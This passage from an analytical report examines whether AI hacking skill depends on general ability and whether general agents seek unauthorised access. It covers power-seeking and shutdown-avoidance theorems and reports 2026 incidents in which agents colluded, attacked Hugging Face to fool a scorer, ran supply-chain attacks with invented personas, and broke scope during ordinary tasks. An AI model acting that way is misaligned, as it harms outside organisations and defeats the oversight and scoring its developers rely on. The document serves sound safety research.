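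Beam's security score was in line with those of comparable open models. It did better than the other Western open models and solved the second-highest number of hard tasks, although it failed 5 of the 14 easy ones. Most models solved nearly all of the easy tasks. This gives some support to the by-product claim, but nobody can tell how well Beam would have done if it had trained on the missing material. Reflection also warns that the scores depend on the scaffold, which it had not adapted for security.

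### Why correlation does not establish necessity

Even a perfect correlation would not show that hacking requires general ability. Suppose an invented laboratory trains four models, each with a larger budget than the last. In this example, hacking depends only on practice at security exercises, and translation depends only on reading translated books:

| Model | Security exercises | Translated books | Hacking score | Translation score |
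|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 2,000 | 3,000 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 4,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 7,000 | 8,000 | 70 | 80 |

The two scores correlate at exactly 1, and a general factor would account for all of the variance, even though neither skill helps the other. The scores rise together only because the laboratory spent more on both kinds of training each time.

Now suppose someone else trains model E on 7,000 security exercises and no books. It scores 70 for hacking and 0 for translation, and the correlation across all five models drops to about 0.25. Nothing about hacking has changed, because the earlier correlation resulted from how one laboratory spent its money.

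Much like the invented laboratory, real ones tend to increase a new model's size, the amount of code it trains on and its practice as an agent all at once. Kearns makes no causal claims about language models' abilities, for the related reason that the data come only from observing finished models.

These comparisons also leave out exceptions such as Mayhem because they include only language models, all of which have had broad training. They therefore can't show whether a narrow system would do as well.

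A weak correlation would not show that hacking is possible without general ability either. Translation requires reading, but since every professional translator can read, small differences in reading ability may hardly predict who translates best. Hacking might likewise require a certain amount of general ability that all the models in a study already have, in which case the differences in their security scores would come from something else.

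If hacking required general ability, no system would be good at hacking but poor at everything else. The 2025 Shanghai results fit that pattern, since no model that scored below 30 on GAIA scored above 10 on PACEbench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.3 on GAIA but only 13.3 on PACEbench, so general ability looks necessary but not sufficient among these models. However, a system that is good only at hacking might be missing from the results only because nobody had tried to build one.

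### Data that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train systems of various sizes on security tasks alone, then run them on the same cyber ranges as the general models. If even one affordable system succeeded on unfamiliar networks, it would show that hacking skill doesn't require general intelligence in practice. Repeated failures by well-funded projects would be evidence that it does, though they couldn't rule out a method nobody had thought of.

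Testing the by-product claim requires general models that differ in only one respect. A developer could make three copies of a half-trained model and give the first extra practice at ordinary programming, the second extra practice as an agent on tasks unrelated to security, and the third extra security exercises. If the first two became much better at hacking, the skill would be at least partly a by-product. If only the third did, the correlations across finished models would come mostly from companies giving their models both kinds of training. This test would cost much less than the experiments that remove security text, which would require repeating all of pretraining.

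Developers could test a model at regular intervals during training and publish its general and security scores alongside a record of what it was learning at the time. They may already have some of this data. If security scores rose before the first security exercise, the rise would be hard to attribute to those exercises. Mythos Preview would be a good first case because its two versions differed so much in security. If Anthropic published general scores for both, outsiders could see whether the model's general abilities had improved by as much.

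These comparisons would need the same scaffold, number of attempts and spending limit for every model, with refusals switched off. Otherwise a cautious model with poor tools could look like a general system that can't hack.

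## The argument that a general system would turn to intrusion

Evaluators switch off a model's refusals to find out what it can do. Researchers use the term "propensity" for what it would do if nobody asked it to hack, which is a separate matter. Marta has all of Fennel & Rowe's passwords and could copy the customer records at any time, but she never has. Similarly, a model could be very good at writing exploits and never use one unasked, while a much weaker model might try to break into every locked server it found.

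People who worry about propensity sometimes say that a general system would "repurpose" its resources for hacking, which could mean two things. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to forecast sales but hasn't given it access to the file server that holds the customer records it needs. The agent might use the programming skill and computing time it already has to break into the server, and then have no further use for hacking once it had the records. Or it might break into other companies' machines to run a bigger forecast on their processors, gaining resources it could then use for anything, including more intrusion. *Superintelligence 8* lists stealing hardware, money and infrastructure among the uses of hacking for an AI system, and all of these are ways of gaining resources.

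An agent could have a reason to break into the file server just because the server was in its way. It would have a reason to steal computing power only if the extra power would improve the forecast and there was time to use it.

### Five premises

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals sounded harmless. Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim in *The Superintelligent Will*. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, a very capable system would not necessarily care about other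 people's property.

Applied to intrusion, the argument needs five premises:

1. The system pursues outcomes, meaning that it chooses actions for their effects on the world.
2. More access or computing power would serve those outcomes.
3. The system's skills carry over to intrusion.
4. Intrusion looks better to the system than the permitted routes.
5. Nothing in the system's aims rules intrusion out.

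If all five premises are true, the system will break in without anyone telling it to. If any of them is false, the argument fails, though the system might still break in by mistake or on someone's orders.

AlphaGo shows how the premises fit together. It effectively meets the first, because it chooses moves for their effect on the result, but it cannot phone its opponent at night. Yudkowsky contrasts it with a general Go player, which could learn that its opponent is human, that tired humans play badly, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. If the calling service required an account, breaking into someone else's would be one more step in the same plan.

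The general player therefore has the same aim as AlphaGo and many more ways to pursue it, but it might not use them. A player as strong as AlphaGo already wins almost every game, so the call would add very little to its chances and could get it disqualified.

### Outcomes and bounded services

Most technology that performs tasks for people has no desires, except in a loose sense, and Gallow wonders in *Instrumental Divergence* why smart technology should be different. Gallow sets this doubt aside, but the engineer Eric Drexler based his account of advanced AI on a similar doubt in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, such as translation or engineering design. Each service performs a bounded task with limited time and resources, then delivers its result. Together they could do everything people want from a general system, including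 developing new services, without any of them having plans for the world at large.

One reply to Drexler is that people will build agents with wider aims anyway, because such agents are useful. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a system able to carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labour, so companies have a strong reason to build one.

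Bounded tasks can also be harmful. The sales forecast is limited to one product and has a deadline, but the agent could still break into the file server to finish it. Drexler's limits are more helpful against the theft of computing power. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the milk.

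### The power-seeking theorems

When we know a system's task, we can check whether more access would help. For example, if the task is a forecast that requires records stored on a server, access to that server would help. Instrumental convergence is a stronger claim because it is supposed to hold even for systems whose goals we don't know.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to make the claim precise. They use Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of states. The agent's actions move it between states with fixed probabilities, and each state gives it a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that earns at least as much reward as any other. The agent's power in a state $s$ is

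$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\!\left[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a set of rewards drawn at random, and $V_R^{*}$ is the total that an optimal policy would earn from $s$ onwards. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

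Power here means the ability to achieve a range of goals, and having more options increases it. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanently shut-down agent stays in one state, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

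Turner and colleagues prove that, in worlds with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to keep options open. Roughly, the symmetry is that one action leads to copies of all the options another action leads to, with only the names of the states changed, and perhaps to extra options. "Tend to" here means that, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle those rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other.

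In their main example, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can stay permanently in any of four states: the shutdown state, one state on the left and two on the right. If it cares only about its average reward over an endless future, and no two rewards are equal, shutting down is best only when the shutdown state has the highest reward of the four, which happens in at most a quarter of the shuffles. In a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of the shuffles.

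Similar reasoning applies to a locked server. Suppose an agent can either open the one file it is allowed to open, or break into the server and choose one of three others. If we assign four different rewards to the files at random, the file with the highest reward will be on the server three times out of four.

But this example assumes that breaking in takes no effort and goes unnoticed. The theorems also assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that it follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents cannot observe everything in most real tasks and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents accumulate resources at others' expense. They also describe one environment in which seeking power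 is a detour for most reward functions.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the counting of states by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make an agent safe by adding enough harmless states. By the same counting, Marta could protect the file server by giving the forecasting agent ten thousand empty folders to open instead. If a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, as one could reply, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

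Thorstad also objects that some shuffles are far less likely than others. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have grown up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffles that favour crime, without making him more likely to commit a crime. Training an AI system does not shuffle its values either. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

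Tarsney defends a weaker version of the thesis. He uses decision trees in which the agent may rank the final outcomes in any order, and concludes that power is a convergent goal, but only in a limited sense, because we often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. If the forecasting agent breaks into the file server, it gets the records but may lose its login to the shop, which would leave it better placed to pursue some goals and worse placed to pursue others. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, but an agent working on a garden-tool forecast is not in that position.

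### Gallow's random desires

Gallow instead chooses an agent's desires at random and works out what it would do. The agent, Sia, is superintelligent and always chooses the action with the highest expected value. Before we learn anything about her desires, we expect every possible world to satisfy them equally well. We also think each world is as likely to exceed that expectation by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount, and that learning how much she likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes another.

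Under these assumptions, if Sia makes a single choice between two actions, such as emailing Marta for the records and breaking in, she is equally likely to prefer either. Records are useful, but Sia can also have desires about how she gets them, and a random agent is as likely to dislike breaking in as to like it. With $n$ actions to choose from, the probability that she prefers any given one is at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25% for three actions and 12.5% for four.

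In more complicated decisions, Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires, towards actions that leave less to chance, and towards actions that lead to more choices later. The first bias could encourage intrusion if her developers planned to change her desires and she could stop them only by breaking into their computers.

The bias against leaving things to chance probably discourages intrusion slightly. If desires follow a normal distribution, Gallow can measure how little an action leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of its possible results, adding the squares and taking the square root. An action with one certain result scores 1, and an action with four equally likely results scores 0.5. The results of a break-in depend on whether Marta notices and how she responds, so a break-in seems likely to score lower than an email.

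The bias towards later choices is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Suppose Sia can take one of five prizes, offered on successive days, and the game ends when she takes one. Only one of her five possible plans is to take the first prize, so if every plan is equally likely, she has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day. Breaking into a server might open up further choices in the same way.

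But having more choices does not necessarily make an agent safer or more powerful. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can end the game safely, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. The bias pushes her towards roulette, because more plans begin that way. She would have only about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds ($(5/6)^{10} \approx 0.16$).

Gallow's result for single choices has little bearing on whether access is useful, because access is useful mainly for what it lets an agent do later. Only the results about sequences of choices address that. A more basic limitation is that nobody trains a system to have random desires. Gallow himself suggests that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to have any other particular desire. We can therefore ask directly whether an agent that wants to finish its forecast would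 do better by breaking in.

### When intrusion looks better

The agent first needs enough skill. General models with their safeguards off have taken over simulated company networks, so the premise that skills carry over is plausible for the best of them. A break-in at Fennel & Rowe might require much less skill, because the file server may be open to every machine in the office. The agent's choice also depends on how skilled it thinks it is, so one that overestimates its skill might try and fail.

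Even an agent that could easily break in might have no reason to. Gallow and Thorstad point out that Bostrom infers from something being useful to have that agents will pursue it. Gallow could achieve more of his goals if he were a billionaire, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and would probably fail. We need to compare all the drawbacks of intrusion with all the drawbacks of the alternatives.

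Suppose the forecasting agent can email Marta, who works two days a week and has a 30% chance of replying by Friday. Breaking in has an 80% chance of getting the records and a 20% chance of detection. A finished forecast is worth 10 on the agent's own scale, an unfinished one is worth 0, and detection costs it $L$, whether or not it gets the records. The expected values are

$$\text{email} = 0.3 \times 10 = 3, \qquad \text{intrusion} = 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2L = 8 - 0.2L$$

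Intrusion looks better if $8 - 0.2L > 3$, or $L < 25$, where $L$ is the loss from detection. To deter the agent, detection has to be at least two and a half times as bad as finishing the forecast is good.

Now suppose the developers have trained the agent to treat detection as a loss of 30. That is enough here, but small changes in the situation can undo it:

| Situation | Intrusion looks better if $L$ is below | Does a loss of 30 deter it? |
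|---|---|---|
| As described | 25 | Yes |
| Marta replies in time with probability 0.7 | 5 | Yes |
| Detection has probability 0.5 | 10 | Yes |
| Detection has probability 0.02 | 250 | No |
| A finished forecast is worth 100 | 250 | No |

Making the permitted route more reliable helps a lot. Marta might protect the server better by arranging for someone to answer requests on her days off than by threatening to switch the agent off. A penalty for detection deters less as the agent gets better at hiding, and a more capable agent would probably be better at hiding.

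An agent whose only aim is to finish Friday's forecast loses nothing if Marta shuts it down on Monday, so $L$ may be close to zero. Bounded aims like those of Drexler's services give a system less reason to gather resources, but they make later punishment less of a deterrent. An agent with long-term plans would lose more from being caught, though it might also gain more from the access.

The calculation assumes that the agent weighs probabilities and values consistently. Some theorists argue that sufficiently optimised systems must do so, because inconsistent choices can lead to guaranteed losses and they expect training to remove such choices. Tarsney makes the same assumption in his proofs but doubts this argument. If the theorists are wrong, an agent might break into the server even when leaving it alone has the higher expected value, or leave it alone when breaking in does.

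### Penalties and prohibitions

A developer could instead try to make the agent dislike intrusion itself, whether or not anyone notices. Suppose the agent counts breaking in as a loss of $M$ on its own scale. With no other penalty, emailing Marta is better whenever $M$ is more than 5, even if detection is impossible. But the agent still weighs this dislike against its other goals, so if a finished forecast were worth 100, $M$ would have to be more than 50.

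A firm prohibition instead removes intrusion from the list of options before the agent compares them. The agent then emails Marta and accepts an expected value of 3, even though breaking in would be worth 8 if nobody could catch it. The agent would do the same if the forecast were worth 100 or a million, because it never calculates the value of breaking in.

People's objections to an act are often stronger than a dislike but weaker than an absolute prohibition. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He admits to occasionally bending such scruples, but not to abandoning them for a large gain. If an AI system had similar values, the argument's last premise would be false for serious break-ins and perhaps true for minor ones.

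The argument allows for such values. Omohundro describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and developers do try to counteract them, so the dispute is about how well they succeed. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about language models, because they understand a good deal about morality and what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

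A model's answer to a question about an obvious atrocity is weak evidence of what it would do forty steps into a difficult task, when a badly protected file server is in its way. Thorstad himself describes simpler systems that learned the wrong lesson from their rewards. One was rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. A model that trains on capture-the-flag tasks earns its reward by breaking in, and might similarly learn to treat any security barrier between it and its goal as part of the exercise.

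Thorstad replies that the known examples come mostly from very simple systems and fall far short of supporting the argument for catastrophe, which requires agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An unrequested break-in at Fennel & Rowe requires only that the agent have the goal of getting the forecast, recognize that the server is an obstacle, and give too little weight to the owners' permission. His objections therefore do little to weaken the case for small intrusions, though they do weaken the inference from small intrusions to large ones.

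Even a firm prohibition works only if the agent recognises what it covers. Suppose the agent finds Marta's password in a shared document it has permission to read. Using it to log in to the file server exploits no software flaw, so an agent forbidden to "hack" might see nothing wrong with it. A broader rule against any action that might be unauthorised would cover this case, but it could also stop the agent from opening an ordinary folder whose owner never said who could use it.

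## What general systems have done when intrusion would help their task

Suppose Fennel & Rowe uses one agent to forecast its sales and another to test its website's security. The security agent gets stuck and attacks the courier firm's computers to find another way in. The forecasting agent breaks into the file server to get its records. Neither had permission, but the security agent had been told to break into something and went too far, while the forecasting agent thought of breaking in on its own. The forecasting agent is therefore much better evidence that general systems turn to hacking when it would help them. Most of the well-documented cases from 2026 involve agents like the security agent.

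### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test in which models try to take control of programs with known flaws. Each agent was told to use one particular flaw and that it would fail if it did anything else, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

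According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Within 13 hours of running their first command on a server, they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

METR thinks the main motive was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Many of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to take control of the program. Agents given impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without attacking their targets, but expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way. They were looking for information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer.

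The agents were wrong about the scorer. In OpenAI's version of the test, the scorer never checked how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

METR had AI agents examine the written reasoning of 100 of the attackers, all of which joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
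|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, was one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI puts more weight on the second reason and describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The disagreement is small, since either a solution or a way to fool the scorer would have served the same purpose.

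The 700 attackers are hard to turn into a rate. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% took part, but most of the others never found the messages. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Each agent could also see that others were already attacking and could use what those others had found, so the decisions were not independent.

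About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, the separate programs that block requests for help with hacking. The agents also ran without the standing instructions OpenAI gives its products, and without the second model that reviews risky actions.

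### AISI's tests

Later that month, AISI found that agents in its own tests had attacked real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models at a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of them, or about 8%, an agent took actions on the real internet that AISI had not authorised, 19 in all. The rate varied a lot between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
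|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the overall figure of 8% depends heavily on how often AISI ran each model. The 21% is also uncertain, because most of the actions came from one agent's long campaign, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind.

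In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access to download tools. OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. The mistake cannot fully explain the behavior, because in other runs agents had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly and still went beyond it. AISI has not established when the agents understood that the people they were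 dealing with were real.

AISI then built a simulation to see whether newer models would do the same thing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software the real target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers here too.

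The increase from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect Astra's greater skill rather than a greater willingness to break the rules, because an attack counted only if it was complete. Astra is a far better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time on the Zero Energy range that Astra solved, as Help Net Security reported in December. If both models attempted the attack equally often, Astra would still complete it more often.

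Counting attempts would avoid this problem. In July, AISI reported how often models tried to cheat on its security tests by doing something prohibited or outside the task, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Every model tested did so at least occasionally, with rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. But cheating includes much milder acts than attacking an outsider's software, so these figures do not show how often models attempt an intrusion.

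According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the 29.2% rate is also for agents that AISI had given a summary of earlier failed attempts. An agent without that summary might well try permitted approaches for longer.

Clearer instructions did not completely solve the problem. Even after AISI specified that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated outsiders. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or because nothing explicitly forbade it. AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, and a model has less reason to hold back if it thinks no real people are affected.

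OpenAI later cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had not quite met the company's standard for staying within its authorised scope and telling users accurately what it had done.

### Agents with other work to do

The best evidence about agents that were not set a hacking task comes from OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The company went back through its training records and found agents that had turned to intrusion during ordinary work:

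- On 8 May 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, but it had no internet access and could not open them. It tried to break into an internal OpenAI service to get online, and failed.
- On 13 May, an agent that needed a missing scientific data file searched for it on Hugging Face using somebody else's login, which was already exposed on the internet.
- An agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make it show a particular time of last update. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed it.
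- An agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the test's set-up to get at the original and copied it.

The spreadsheet agent closely resembles the forecasting agent at Fennel & Rowe. It tried to break in because it could not reach the documents it needed, although nobody had mentioned hacking to it. The agent looking for the data file did something like finding Marta's password in a shared document and using it.

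These cases show that a general system can turn to intrusion during ordinary work, but not how often this happens. OpenAI picked them out of a review of millions of runs and gives no rate for this behaviour. It reports only that such probing became more common during one training run. The agents were still in training, so a finished model might behave better.

Help Net Security reported that in September 2026 the Australian prime minister confirmed a break-in outside the laboratory, in which an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. Without knowing what the agent had been asked to do, nobody can say whether it went beyond a hacking task or turned to hacking while doing a different one.

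OpenAI claims its newer models behave better in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass controls or take excessive access in realistic browsing and office tasks. The model's system card also says it is better at staying within its authorised scope, and refers to a simulation on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. AISI's results don't contradict this, because a model could be more careful in office tasks but more reckless in a security test. However, OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and it did not anticipate what its agents would do in July.

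### A choice between two tools

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test. To measure willingness separately from skill, they gave each model simulated tools that would do the difficult part. In one case, an agent needs to read system logs and has both a safe tool and a harmful one that breaks through the access controls. The agent is told that either tool will do the job and is warned of the damage the harmful one would cause. Whenever the agent uses the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message.

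The researchers then increased the pressure on the agent, for example with a deadline or a shortage of resources. They combined 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure to make 5,874 tasks. The tasks cover security, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", in which a system copies or spreads itself without human oversight.

Models chose the harmful tool much more often under pressure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. The tools' names also affected the results. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tools had alarming names and 59.3% when they had innocent ones, although the warnings about the consequences stayed the same. A model that avoids a tool called "forced access" may therefore still break in using a tool with an innocent name.

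The test usefully supplements the OpenAI cases because the agents' tasks don't require them to break any rules. It is less informative about whether a model would think of intrusion on its own, because the researchers have already given it the harmful tool. Because the safe tool never works, the score measures how often models break a rule rather than fail the task, not how often they would break one in an office where the permitted method usually works.

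Sehwag and colleagues also conclude that a model's general capability is "largely decoupled" from its propensity to choose harmful tools. If the correlation were 0.10, the two would share only 1% of their variance ($0.10^2 = 0.01$), and we could infer almost nothing about which of two models was safer from which was more capable. But a correlation estimated from a few models is imprecise. With a dozen models, a measured correlation of 0.10 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

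Even a correlation of zero would not mean that capability is irrelevant to the danger. The test gives every model the same powers, so a weak model that is inclined to break in looks as dangerous as a strong one, though outside the test it would usually fail. A weak correlation does count against the view that models become safer as they become more capable, and against the view that greater capability by itself makes them more inclined to break in. The differences between models probably have more to do with how each company trains them to behave.

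### Why the agents did it

The simplest explanation is that the agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

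This fits the premise that agents break in when intrusion looks better than the permitted routes. In the forecasting example, where Marta had a 30% chance of replying in time, the penalty for detection had to be at least 25 to deter the agent. If she were certain not to reply, the penalty would have to be at least 40. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but permitted routes can also fail in ordinary work because of broken links, missing files or people on holiday.

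Some agents' behaviour is harder to explain as pursuit of a score. METR describes agents that risked ruining their own attempts so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Several thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so they had less to lose. Even so, one of these hesitated before giving up a very large remaining computing budget, and another wrote that it should "obey" the collective. OpenAI had trained its models to work together using a special tool, and thinks the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to be working alone.

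Training may also explain why the agents tried to get their scores by breaking in. The agent that changed the time on the social media post received a reward for it, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the exchange of messages the longer it let them work. Both explanations could be true, since an agent can pursue a score in a way it learned in training. OpenAI's training cannot explain what Mythos 5, Anthropic's model, did, although Anthropic may have rewarded similar behaviour without noticing.

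Misunderstood permission is a weaker explanation, though it fits some of AISI's cases. In the simulation, Astra often asked for permission to attack and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. At Hugging Face, many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and carried on anyway. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". METR searched a sample of the records and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

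The agents acquired resources. Two thirds of the 100 in METR's analysis were interested in infrastructure or login details, and the group took over a machine outside OpenAI that gave them better access to the internet. Agents with many different tasks shared the machine, which is roughly what we would expect from the argument about instrumental goals. However, there is only weak evidence that they wanted resources for anything beyond ExploitGym. One of the main coordinating agents hoped that Hugging Face's machines were connected to its own target. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, though its run ended soon afterwards and it may have run out of time.

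The attack at Hugging Face also shows that an agent may seek access that wouldn't help it. The agents already had flags that would have passed, but they attacked because they believed more access would help. A more capable agent might make fewer such mistakes, which would prevent some intrusions and make others more successful.

The last premise, that nothing in the system's aims rules out intrusion, seems to have been mostly, but not entirely, true of these agents. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another wanted to email a real researcher from a hacked machine to ask for access to some data, and asked the group first. A third objected that this would be social engineering, and the email was never sent. Such concerns rarely stopped an agent from attacking computers. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

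Better instructions seem to help a lot. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions used in OpenAI's products. The number of intrusions that remain depends on the starting rate and the number of agents. If one run in 20 led to an intrusion without those instructions, a hundredfold reduction would make it one in 2,000, and a company that ran a million such agents could still expect about 500 intrusions.
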